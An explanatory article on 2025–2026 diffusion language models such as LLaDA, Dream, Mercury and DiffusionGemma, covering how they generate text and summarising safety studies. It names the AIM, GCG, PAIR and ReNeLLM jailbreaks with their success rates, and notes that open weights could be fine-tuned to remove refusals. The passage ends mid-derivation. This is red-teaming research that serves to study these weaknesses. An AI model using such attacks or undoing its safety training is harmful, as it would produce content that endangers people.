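# Safety and alignment of the diffusion language models released in 2025

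## How does a diffusion language model write text?

A diffusion language model writes by restoring corrupted text. It starts with a block of positions that hold no information, guesses the text for every position at once, keeps some of the guesses, and repeats this until the block reads as finished text. Most language models in use are autoregressive, which means they write from left to right, one small piece at a time, and never change what they have written.

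Diffusion language models take their method from image generators, which learn to turn noise into pictures. Researchers first applied it to language in 2021, according to *Continuous diffusion language models*, a blog history by a researcher who worked on two of the early systems. The results lagged well behind autoregressive models until 2025, when models such as LLaDA, Mercury and Gemini Diffusion closed most of the gap. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports that the open diffusion models match or nearly match autoregressive ones of similar size and training data. Most of what researchers know about making language models safe comes from autoregressive models, and how much of it applies to diffusion models depends on how they produce text.

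### The autoregressive chain rule

Both types of model handle text as tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. LLaDA's vocabulary has 126,464 entries. A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$, and an autoregressive model does this with the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

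The probability of the text "cats like fish" is the probability of "cats" as the first token, times the probability of "like" after "cats", times the probability of "fish" after "cats like". This rule is exact for every distribution. A model can also use it to write text by sampling the first token, feeding it back in, sampling the second, and so on.

An autoregressive model needs one pass through the network per token. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the bottleneck is memory traffic. A chip serving a single user takes far longer to fetch the model's weights and stored context than to compute with them, and it repeats the fetch for every token. A model that could finalize twenty tokens in one pass would need only one fetch for all twenty.

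The chain rule works for tokens in any order, not just left to right. A model could choose the last token first, then the fifth, then the second, as long as it conditions each choice on the tokens already in place. Masked diffusion, the most common variant of text diffusion, relies on this property.

### Training on masked text

LLaDA is the 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. A training step starts with a text $x$ from the training data and a masking rate $t$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The procedure then replaces each token, independently and with probability $t$, by a mask symbol, so that on average a share $t$ of the text disappears. The network receives the damaged text $x_t$ and outputs, for every masked position, a probability for each entry in the vocabulary.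 The loss measures how much probability the true tokens received:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the set of masked positions and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Each term is zero if the network gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

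The factor $1/t$ makes losses at different masking rates comparable. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about 10 tokens and a rate of 0.9 about 90, so the second sum has about nine times as many terms. Dividing by $t$ turns both sums into estimates of the loss for all 100 tokens. Because the rate is random, LLaDA trains on texts with anything from a single masked word to every word masked. BERT, an older network for understanding text, also learned to fill in masked words, but at a fixed rate, so it got no practice with texts that were almost entirely masked.

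A second stage of training teaches the model to answer prompts. Nie and colleagues used 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, and masked tokens only in the responses. They padded short responses with end-of-text tokens and trained the model to predict these like any other token. As a result, LLaDA can write a short answer in a long space by filling the remainder with end-of-text tokens, which the software then removes.

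### Why the loss gives a likelihood bound

Multiplying an autoregressive model's conditional probabilities gives the exact probability it assigns to a text. There is no equally direct calculation for a masked diffusion model, because it can produce the same text by revealing the tokens in many different orders. The text's true probability is an average over all these orders, and a text of ten tokens has 3,628,800 of them.

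The training loss supplies a computable substitute. Suppose a sampler picks an order $\sigma$ at random and reveals one token at a time in that order. For any one order, the chain rule gives the probability $p_\sigma(x)$, and the model's overall probability $p_\theta(x)$ is the average of $p_\sigma(x)$ over all orders. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

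$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\big(x_{\sigma(n)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(n-1)}\big)\right]$$

It remains to show that the right-hand side is the training loss with its sign reversed. When $l$ tokens are still hidden, each is equally likely to come next in a random order, so the expected term is the sum of $\log p_\theta$ over the hidden positions, divided by $l$. The full expression adds up these averages for $l = 1, 2, \dots, L$. We can get the same total on average by drawing a single $l$ uniformly at random and multiplying by $L$, which makes the weight on the sum $L/l$. This weight is one divided by the masked fraction of the text, which is the $1/t$ in the loss. Masking exactly $l$ tokens and masking each token independently with probability $t$ give the same result on average. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly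 Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) established this equivalence between masked diffusion and autoregression in random order. The right-hand side is a likelihood bound, also known as the evidence lower bound or ELBO.

Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, derived the same loss in a different way. They treated the partly masked texts as hidden intermediate states, started from the standard bound for a process with a finite number of steps, and let that number go to infinity. Their models came within 15 to 25 percent of autoregressive models on perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. The diffusion figure comes from a bound, so the true perplexity may be lower.

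The bound has limits as a substitute for the real probability. It is exact only if the model gives the text the same probability whatever order the tokens are revealed in, which a trained network need not do. Estimating it takes many passes through the network. Nie and colleagues needed more than 1,000 random maskings for a stable value when they masked each token independently, and 128 when they fixed the number of masked tokens in each masking. The bound also assumes a sampler that reveals one token at a time in random order. Samplers used in practice reveal several tokens at a time and choose which ones, so their output can follow a different distribution.

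### Sampling, step by step

LLaDA writes text by reversing the masking process used in its training. The user or developer chooses the number of denoising steps and the length of the canvas, which is the block of positions that the model fills and refines together. Each step is one pass of the network over the canvas, followed by a choice of which predictions to keep.

In this example, the model answers the prompt "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" on a canvas of eight tokens in four steps. The schedule divides time evenly and the masked share falls from 100 percent to 75, 50, 25 and 0, so two more tokens stay visible after each step. The predictions below are invented, but the procedure is LLaDA's.

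| Step | Predictions for the masked positions | Kept | Canvas afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The, Eiffel, Tower, is, in, Paris, in, France | Eiffel, Tower | □ Eiffel Tower □ □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | The, is, in, Paris, comma, Paris | The, Paris | The Eiffel Tower □ □ Paris □ □ |
| 3 | stands, in, comma, France | in, France | The Eiffel Tower □ in Paris □ France |
| 4 | stands, comma | stands, comma | The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, France |

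In the first step, the network takes the prompt and eight masks as input and predicts all eight tokens at once. The sampler keeps the two predictions with the highest probability and turns the other six positions back into masks, which is called remasking. In the next step, the network predicts those six positions again, without the discarded guesses but with "Eiffel Tower" in its input. The predicted verb in this example changes from "is" to "stands" during the process. The process ends after the last planned step, when no masks remain.

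Mathematically, the reverse process should remask tokens at random. Nie and colleagues instead keep the most confident predictions, a heuristic they adopted because it works better in practice. Other samplers keep every prediction whose probability exceeds a threshold, or the single most probable one if none does, so the number of tokens kept per step varies with the difficulty of the text. With any of these methods, using fewer steps speeds up generation but usually lowers the quality of the text.

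### Attention in both directions, infilling and blocks

LLaDA's network is a transformer, the same design that autoregressive models use. Transformers rely on attention, an operation that lets each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. Autoregressive models restrict attention to earlier positions, but LLaDA lets each position attend to the whole sequence, so a word near the end can affect the prediction of a word near the beginning.

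One test of this compared how well models complete famous Chinese poems forwards and backwards. Given a line, LLaDA produced the next line in 48.8 percent of cases and the preceding line in 42.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.7 percent forwards and 34.3 percent backwards. LLaDA's results are more even, but its backward lead is smaller over Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model close to its size, which scored 38.0 percent backwards.

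Two-way attention also lets the model fill masked gaps while the surrounding text stays fixed, which is called infilling. This needs no special training, because every training example is already a text with gaps in arbitrary places. A user can write the first and last sentence of a paragraph and have the model supply the middle, or lay out a template with headings and blanks. Yu and colleagues consider this control over length, format and even the structure of the reasoning one of the main attractions of the approach. Autoregressive models can also learn to fill gaps, and on a code-infilling test Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B scored 73.3, compared with 73.8 for the base version of LLaDA. Unlike autoregressive models, diffusion models allow a fixed token at any position, including the middle or the end of an answer the model has not yet begun.

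Two-way attention requires more computation. An autoregressive model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them, since later tokens never affect those results. In LLaDA, a newly revealed token can change the calculation at every position, so the network has to process the full sequence again at each step. Yu and colleagues note that without further optimisation, such a model is no faster than an autoregressive one, even though it predicts tokens in parallel.

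Block decoding recovers much of the loss. The sampler divides the answer into blocks, finishes the first with the denoising loop, adds it to the context, and starts the next. It works through the blocks from left to right but can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. LLaDA offers this as a sampling option, although the model was trained on whole sequences. Block diffusion models are trained for it directly. They apply the chain rule to blocks instead of tokens and can store the results for finished blocks. The method becomes ordinary autoregression if each block is one token, and full diffusion if a single block covers the entire answer. DiffusionGemma, an open model that Google DeepMind made by retraining its autoregressive Gemma 4, uses blocks of 256 tokens, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes four blocks.

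### Tokens that stay and tokens that can change

In standard masked diffusion, a token that is kept after one step stays in the text through all later steps. LLaDA's sampler, for example, remasks only the predictions it has just made. In the example above, "Eiffel" could not have changed after step 1.

The rule follows from the training process. Masking hides tokens but never swaps one word for another, so every visible token in a training example is correct. Sahoo and colleagues build this into the model, which copies visible tokens to the output unchanged. During sampling, however, the visible tokens are the model's own guesses. If a guess is wrong, it stays, and the model has to fit the remaining text around it.

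DiffusionGemma uses a different kind of corruption, which *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a paper on safer sampling, calls uniform-state diffusion. Training replaces tokens with random entries from the vocabulary rather than a mask symbol. Since any token may be noise, the network has to predict every position again, including those that already look right.

Its sampler begins with a canvas of 256 random tokens. At each step the network reads the context and the whole canvas, together with a numerical summary of its previous predictions, and outputs a probability distribution for every position. The sampler draws a candidate token from each distribution and ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of the distribution's spread that is zero when one token has all the probability. It accepts candidates from the lowest entropy upwards until their entropies add up to a small limit, 0.1 in the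 standard settings, and overwrites all other positions with new random tokens. The next step ranks all 256 positions again, so the sampler can replace a token it accepted earlier with another candidate or a random token if the developing text makes the earlier one less likely.

The loop ends when the average entropy has fallen to 0.005 or less and the most likely token at every position is the same as in the previous step. Google DeepMind sets a limit of 48 steps and reports an average of about 12, or roughly 20 tokens per step. Code takes fewer steps than ordinary prose, and hard programming problems take more than easy ones. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can revise a token during this process, and later tokens can influence earlier ones, without any of this showing in the finished text. Once a block is complete, its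 tokens are as permanent as those of an autoregressive model.

Hybrids of the two designs mix masks with random replacements during training. According to Yu and colleagues, the aim is to let masked models correct their earlier errors.

### The cost of filling positions in parallel

Revision matters partly because parallel predictions are not reliable as a set, however good the network is.

Suppose a prompt leaves two positions open, and the right answers are "New York" and "Los Angeles", each with probability one half. A perfect model assigns equal probability to "New" and "Los" in the first position, and to "York" and "Angeles" in the second. If the sampler draws the two tokens independently, it produces each of the four possible pairs a quarter of the time, so half of its outputs are mismatches, "New Angeles" or "Los York". If it draws the tokens in turn, the second prediction takes the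 first token into account, so "York" always follows "New" and "Angeles" always follows "Los".

The general form of the problem is that a denoising step treats the tokens it samples as independent, given what is already on the canvas:

$$q(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on this error. For one-step generation, the distance between the sampler's distribution and the true one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at least the total correlation of the tokens, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. In the two-cities example, each token has one bit of uncertainty and so does the pair, so the error is at least $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit, however well the model is trained. Using more steps lowers this minimum, which reaches zero when the sampler reveals tokens one by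 one.

How much this lowers quality depends on the task. Copying a list is unaffected, because the input alone determines each output token. Shuffling a list is much harder, because each item may appear only once. By Kang and colleagues' formula, an ideal model that shuffles four items in one step gets a valid result 9 percent of the time, and 38 percent if it places two items per step. Both figures fall towards zero as the list grows. When the team fine-tuned a version of LLaDA on these list tasks, its accuracy followed the predictions. Parallel decoding also severely reduced quality on their benchmark of more realistic tasks, all trivial for people and for autoregressive models.

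The usual remedy is to keep only confident predictions, which works for the two cities. With a threshold above one half, neither position qualifies, so the sampler reveals a single token and the other then becomes certain. DiffusionGemma's entropy budget serves the same purpose, since tokens that are each nearly certain are unlikely to conflict. But a sampler can be confident in each token and still get the whole sequence wrong. If the instruction is to replace one random item in a list of ten, each item has a 90 percent chance of staying the same. A sampler that takes the most likely token wherever its probability exceeds, say, 0.8 accepts all ten original items at once and never makes the replacement.

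If a masked model keeps "New" and "Angeles" in the same step, it cannot change either word later. DiffusionGemma also draws its tokens independently within a step, but it can correct the mismatched pair in the next step if it has not yet finished the canvas.

### Safety terms

Studies of how these models handle dangerous requests share a small vocabulary.

- Safety training is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests while it continues to answer ordinary ones.
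- A refusal is a response that declines a harmful request.
- A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.
- The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer, according to either a keyword search or a second model that acts as judge.

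## Which diffusion language models came out in 2025, and what safety work came with them?

At least eight notable diffusion language models came out in 2025, and their makers wrote mainly about speed and benchmark scores. Five of the eight have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The makers of Mercury, Gemini Diffusion and Seed Diffusion kept the weights private.

In the table, sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

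| Model (2025) | Size | Starting point | Access | Post-training | Safety data or tests from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA (February) | 8B | from scratch | open weights | supervised fine-tuning | names no safety data and no safety benchmark |
| Dream 7B (April) | 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | open weights | supervised fine-tuning | no safety test among its listed evaluations |
| Gemini Diffusion (May) | undisclosed | undisclosed | demo with waitlist | undisclosed | nothing in the launch note or on the product page |
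| MMaDA (May) | 8B | LLaDA 8B | open weights | fine-tuning on reasoning, reinforcement learning | – |
| LLaDA 1.5 (May) | 8B | LLaDA 8B | open weights | preference training | – |
| Mercury (report in June) | undisclosed | – | playground and paid access | – | – |
| Seed Diffusion (August) | undisclosed | – | closed | – | – |
| LLaDA2.0 (December) | 16B and 100B | Ling 2.0 models | open weights | supervised fine-tuning, preference training | names safety as an aim, in general terms |

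### LLaDA, Mercury and Gemini Diffusion

Nie and colleagues at Renmin University of China and the technology company Ant Group built LLaDA to find out whether the abilities of large language models depend on generating text from left to right. Its main training run took 130,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, about as much as an autoregressive model of the same size would need for the same data. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, LLaDA scored 65.9 against 65.4 for Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which was trained on more than six times as much text. LLaDA did worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, scoring 49.8 against 57.6.

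The LLaDA team stopped after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on pairs of prompts and responses. They name code, mathematics, instruction-following and structured data as subjects of those pairs, and their 15 benchmarks cover general tasks, mathematics, code and Chinese. The chat version scored slightly below LLaMA3 8B Instruct, which they attribute to the lack of reinforcement learning. The difference in training also complicates any safety comparison between the two. Meta trained its chat model to refuse harmful requests, so if LLaMA3 refuses more often than LLaDA, the difference in how they generate text may not be the reason.

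Inception's Mercury was the first commercial diffusion language model. In *Introducing Mercury, the first commercial-scale diffusion large language model*, the company opened a coding model to the public in an online playground and offered businesses access through an API or on their own machines. *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025), the technical report that followed, covers coding models in two sizes, Mini and Small. On Nvidia H100 chips, Mini writes up to 1,109 tokens per second and Small up to 737, according to *Ultra-Fast Diffusion-based Language Models*, a summary of the report. Inception says its models are up to ten times faster than autoregressive models designed for speed.

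Google released Gemini Diffusion on 20 May 2025 as an experimental demo, and Google's *Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model* (2025) invited people to join a waitlist. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* compares the model with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Google's small autoregressive model of the time, on ten benchmarks. Gemini Diffusion scored higher on four and lower on six. On five of the six coding tests, the two models were within 2.4 points of each other. For example, Gemini Diffusion scored 30.9 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and Flash-Lite scored 28.5. On the sixth, SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, Gemini Diffusion scored 22.9 percent and Flash-Lite scored 28.5.

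It also did slightly better on competition mathematics (23.3 against 20.0), but was well behind on graduate-level science questions (40.4 against 56.5) and a multilingual knowledge test (69.1 against 79.0). Google DeepMind described these results as comparable to those of "much larger models" but did not give the size of either model.

The model generated 1,479 tokens per second after a fixed delay of 0.84 seconds, so a 500-token answer would take about 1.2 seconds, most of it the delay.

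### Conversion from autoregressive models

Most of the larger diffusion models began as autoregressive ones, because conversion takes far less training than starting from scratch. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. An autoregressive network uses the internal state at each position to predict the next token. Dream keeps this offset when it fills in masked tokens, so the new training does not disrupt what the network had already learned. The conversion took 580 billion tokens, a quarter of what LLaDA used, and Dream beat LLaDA on every kind of task in the paper's comparison.

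Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, used a different method at a much larger scale. They treated an autoregressive model as a block diffusion model with one-token blocks. Starting from two Ling 2.0 models, they raised the block length to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, where a single block covers the whole training text. After training at that length for a long time, they reduced it in stages to a small value such as 32, which makes the finished model faster.

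Both teams started with base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Base models haven't been trained to refuse requests, so any refusals have to come from the post-training after conversion. Ye and colleagues post-trained Dream on 1.8 million prompt-response pairs from two public collections, Tulu 3 and SmolLM 2. Tulu 3 includes examples of declining harmful requests, and Dream may have learned to refuse from those, but none of the evaluations the team lists would show whether it did.

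Bie and colleagues state that they post-trained both LLaDA2.0 models for safety and instruction following. After supervised fine-tuning they applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. How much this affects refusals depends on how many of the answer pairs concern harmful requests, which their general statement of aims does not specify.

### Mercury 3, DiffusionGemma and other successors

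Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduced Mercury 3, the most recent major release, on 19 October 2026. The model has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1, writes 1,068 tokens per second, and has a context window of a million tokens. It outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast, cheap models of OpenAI and Anthropic, on a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. Its predecessor, Mercury 2.5, was already the largest diffusion language model anyone had trained, as far as Inception knew, according to *Introducing Mercury 2.5*.

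Customers use Mercury 3 for telephone support, tutoring, and agents that operate a web browser. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Stefano Ermon, Inception's chief executive, also described using swarms of Mercury 3 agents to improve the model itself. The launch post contains no safety evaluation. This omission matters more than it did for the first Mercury, a coding assistant, because an agent on a live website can act on a harmful instruction as well as answer it.

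DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, is the main open counterpart. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion per token, because it routes each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Google DeepMind converted it from Gemma 4, using less than a tenth as much training text as Gemma 4 required. On one H100 chip, it generates roughly 1,500 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 204 for Gemma 4, or 303 when Gemma 4 uses a helper that drafts several tokens ahead. This advantage shrinks as more users share the chip, and at about 32 simultaneous requests Gemma 4, which is autoregressive, begins to produce more text in total.

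Other open model families have also grown. NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion models combine autoregressive and diffusion training and have up to 35 billion parameters, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026). NVIDIA reports that they have two to eight times the throughput of comparable autoregressive models. LLaDA2.0 has a successor, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, which also has 100 billion parameters.

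### The safety evaluation of DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's technical report on DiffusionGemma covers knowledge, mathematics, code, images and tool use, but has no safety evaluation. In the model card, which accompanies the download, Google writes that the model underwent the same safety evaluations as the company's proprietary Gemini models, with both automated and human tests. The listed policy areas are child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The testers switched off all safety filters, so the results concern the model alone. They found "minimal policy violations", large improvements over Gemma 3, and few unjustified refusals.

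The card gives no figures for any of this, and it compares DiffusionGemma's safety with the older Gemma 3 and 3n families instead of Gemma 4, the model it came from. Some of the text may not be specific to DiffusionGemma. It describes results "across all model sizes", although DiffusionGemma has only one size, and the section opens with the same sentence as the safety chapter of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). It is unclear from the card whether Google reran every test after the conversion.

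It is unclear whether Gemma 4's safety training survived the conversion to DiffusionGemma. Unlike Dream and LLaDA2.0, DiffusionGemma started from a fully post-trained model, which already had refusal training. The conversion then changed the weights in two further stages of training, and further training can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. For the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, Google DeepMind adapted Gemma 4's training data. It lists helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction-following among the targets, but not safety.

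Independent testing of the Gemma family gives another reason to ask for figures. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for varied attack prompts, which succeeded against Gemma 4 in 12.3 percent of cases and against Gemma 3 in 33.7 percent, consistent with Google's account of an improvement. Gemma 4's results varied widely by category of harm. Four categories were at or near zero, but misinformation, which is not one of the five areas on DiffusionGemma's card, reached 52.8 percent. Gemma 3 had also done worse than Gemma 2, and the study tentatively suggests that adding image input may have disturbed the earlier safety training. It recommends a full safety evaluation after any change of architecture, which would include a switch from autoregression to diffusion.

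DiffusionGemma's weights can also generate text left to right, which allows an unusually clean comparison between diffusion and left-to-right generation. Google DeepMind used this to measure capabilities, and the scores below are for when the models reason before answering.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
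| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |

Both models in the first two columns write left to right, so the drop between those columns comes from the retraining. The third column uses the same weights as the second, so the further drop comes from writing by diffusion. In competition mathematics, retraining lowers the score by about 4 points and diffusion lowers it by another 15. In programming and broad knowledge, retraining causes most of the drop. Testing the same three set-ups with harmful requests would show whether a change in refusals came from lost safety training or from diffusion itself, but neither the report nor the card includes that experiment.

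### What outsiders can test

Outside testers of a closed model have only prompts and answers to work with, so they have to estimate even basic facts such as its speed. Google DeepMind estimated that Mercury 2 writes 600 tokens per second on seven benchmarks, by timing API requests and fitting a formula with a fixed delay, a time per input token and a time per output token. Inception, the model's developer, reports about 1,000. Different chips or test questions could explain the gap, but nobody outside Inception can easily check which.

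Safety tests of a closed service run into the same problem, because a refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter around it. The final answer also doesn't show earlier revisions, so a tester could record that Gemini Diffusion refused a prompt, but not whether the model had first drafted a harmful answer.

With open weights, a researcher can save the canvas after every denoising step, along with the probabilities the network gave to each token. Engels and colleagues used this access to study how far people can follow DiffusionGemma's intermediate work. A researcher can also change the number of steps or the remasking rule to see whether refusals depend on it, or fix a few words in the middle of an answer and let the model fill in the rest. Independent studies of refusal in diffusion models rely heavily on LLaDA and Dream for this reason. Their results therefore come from two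 models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with little documented safety training, and may not carry over to Mercury 3 or Gemini Diffusion.

Open weights also let users undo safety training. Google DeepMind published a toolkit with DiffusionGemma for fine-tuning that needs little compute. In its main example, training about 8 million added parameters on two A100 chips raised the model's accuracy on Sudoku puzzles from zero to 84 percent. Someone with the same equipment and a set of harmful prompts and answers could use the method to train the model to comply with harmful requests.

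## Do they refuse harmful requests as reliably as autoregressive models?

Tests so far suggest that open diffusion models refuse harmful requests about as reliably as autoregressive models. Diffusion models differ much more from one another. In one test with 400 harmful requests, Dream gave no harmful answers and MMaDA gave harmful answers to 29 percent, although both use masked diffusion.

Most of the evidence comes from two studies. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu et al., 2025) tested four general-purpose diffusion models and three coding models. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen et al., 2026) tested LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, and argued that denoising itself makes a model harder to jailbreak.

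### Plain requests

Both teams used HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and JailbreakBench, a set of 100. They scored the answers with a judge model and with a keyword search, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge model found harmful when the teams sent the requests unmodified. A dash marks a model that He and colleagues did not test.

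| Model | HarmBench, Wen | HarmBench, He | JailbreakBench, Wen | JailbreakBench, He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 17.7 | 22 | 0 | 15 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 16.7 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Dream 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MMaDA | 29.0 | – | 33 | – |
| DiffuCoder 7B Instruct | 22.0 | – | 29 | – |
| Dream-Coder 7B | 30.8 | – | 37 | – |

LLaDA scores much worse on the keyword measure. In Wen and colleagues' HarmBench test, 49.8 percent of its answers contained no refusal phrase, nearly three times the share that the judge classified as harmful. The two measures can differ because models sometimes evade a request or drift off topic without declining it.

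Training probably explains more of the difference in these models' results than how they generate text, since all of them use masked diffusion. MMaDA is LLaDA with further training on reasoning, and it gave harmful answers to 33 percent of JailbreakBench requests, while LLaDA gave none. Dream-Coder, the programming counterpart of Dream, did worse than any other model in the table, while Dream did best. Dream may have been the safest because its training data included refusals.

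Autoregressive models vary just as widely. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of safety training data, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 percent of requests in a benchmark of clearly harmful prompts. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attack success fell by more than 20 points between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, although both are autoregressive. A 20-point gap between a diffusion model and an autoregressive one could therefore have nothing to do with diffusion.

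### Sensitivity to the test settings

The two teams' results for LLaDA on JailbreakBench, 0 and 15 percent, differ too much to be explained by chance. If the true rate were 15 percent, the probability of 100 harmless answers in a row would be less than one in ten million.

Wen and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as the judge, while He and colleagues used GPT-4o. But the keyword scores, which don't involve a judge, differed even more, at 0 and 29 percent. Unless the two keyword lists were very different, LLaDA must have produced different answers in the two tests.

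One known difference between the two studies is output length. Wen et al. had the models fill 512 tokens in 32 denoising steps, an average of 16 tokens per step, while He et al. used 128 tokens in 32 steps, or 4 per step. But LLaDA's keyword scores on HarmBench were similar under the two settings, at 49.8 and 53 percent, so the cause of the JailbreakBench gap remains unclear.

In individual cases, the space available for an answer can affect whether the model refuses. Wen and colleagues show one example in which LLaDA 1.5 declined to answer a sensitive question when given little space. Given more space for the same question, it first acknowledged that the topic was sensitive and then provided content that could be harmful. They hypothesize that two-way attention lets the model take later positions into account, so the available length affects what it writes at the start. An autoregressive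 model has no information about how much space is left. The hypothesis is plausible because a one-line refusal on a 512-token canvas requires nearly 500 end-of-text tokens.

However, a single example can't establish a trend, and the JailbreakBench results suggest the opposite one, since He and colleagues used the shorter outputs and found more harmful answers. Testing the same requests at several lengths, with one judge, would show whether output length makes a difference. He and colleagues varied the length between 128 and 512 tokens, but only for their own attack, which worked well at every length.

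### Attacks designed for autoregressive models

Wen and colleagues also ran four well-known attacks, all of which researchers or users had developed against autoregressive models:

- AIM is a role-play prompt that spread online in 2023.
- GCG uses the network's gradients to search for a string of tokens that pushes the model towards agreeing.
- PAIR has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly, guided by a judge's scores.
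- ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it inside a different task.

The table shows their HarmBench results. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers without a refusal phrase, and the second is the percentage that the judge found harmful.

| Attack | LLaDA | Dream 7B | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 / 17.7 | 2.8 / 0.0 | 87.3 / 29.0 |
| AIM | 4.8 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
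| GCG | 55.3 / 24.3 | 24.2 / 6.7 | 81.0 / 19.3 |
| PAIR | 63.7 / 43.6 | 20.2 / 1.5 | 93.0 / 40.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 98.0 / 34.2 | 83.9 / 6.5 | 42.5 / 2.5 |

Some older attacks work on LLaDA. PAIR more than doubled its rate of harmful answers, and with ReNeLLM the rate reached 80 percent on JailbreakBench. AIM, however, made LLaDA refuse almost everything. The AIM prompt was widely known by 2025, so the training data may have included examples of refusing it.

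Some of the low harmfulness numbers don't reflect refusals. Under ReNeLLM, 83.9 percent of Dream's answers contained no refusal phrase, but the judge found only 6.5 percent harmful. The same attack lowered MMaDA's rate of harmful answers from 29.0 to 2.5 percent. On a third benchmark, StrongREJECT, 92.7 percent of MMaDA's answers under ReNeLLM had no refusal phrase, yet they scored only 9.4 out of 100 for harmfulness. The models probably failed at the convoluted task. A model too weak to follow an attacker's instructions looks safe on these tests, but this protection disappears as models improve.

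Wen and colleagues compared the four general-purpose diffusion models with two autoregressive ones under two jailbreaks, AIM and PAIR, and found their defences "comparable". They judged the diffusion models comparable or slightly better at refusing harmful requests made without a jailbreak. A paper by He and colleagues cites this work as evidence that existing jailbreaks are much less effective against diffusion models, a stronger conclusion than Wen and colleagues drew.

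### The case that denoising protects

He et al. began by testing the GCG attack on LLaDA 1.5. It succeeded on 16 percent of the JailbreakBench requests, compared with about 50 percent reported in earlier work for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. In the intermediate steps, words of agreement such as "Sure" sometimes appeared early and were later replaced by a refusal. They concluded that denoising gradually filters out unsafe text.

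To make this precise, they number the steps backwards, from $T$, when every position is masked, to 0, when the text is finished. Let $x_t$ be the partly finished text at step $t$, which is random because the sampler draws tokens at random, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of safe texts. The distance to safety is the probability that the text lies outside this set:

$$D(x_t, \mathcal{S}) = 1 - P(x_t \in \mathcal{S})$$

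A distance of 0.8 means that the text has a 20 percent chance of being safe. He and colleagues then assume that every step shrinks the distance by at least some factor $\alpha_t$, which is smaller than 1:

$$D(x_{t-1}, \mathcal{S}) \le \alpha_t \, D(x_t, \mathcal{S})$$

Suppose an attack has pushed the distance up to $\delta$ when $t^*$ steps remain. Applying the assumption once for each remaining step gives a limit on the probability that the finished answer is unsafe:

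$$D(x_0, \mathcal{S}) \le \delta \prod_{t=1}^{t^*} \alpha_t$$

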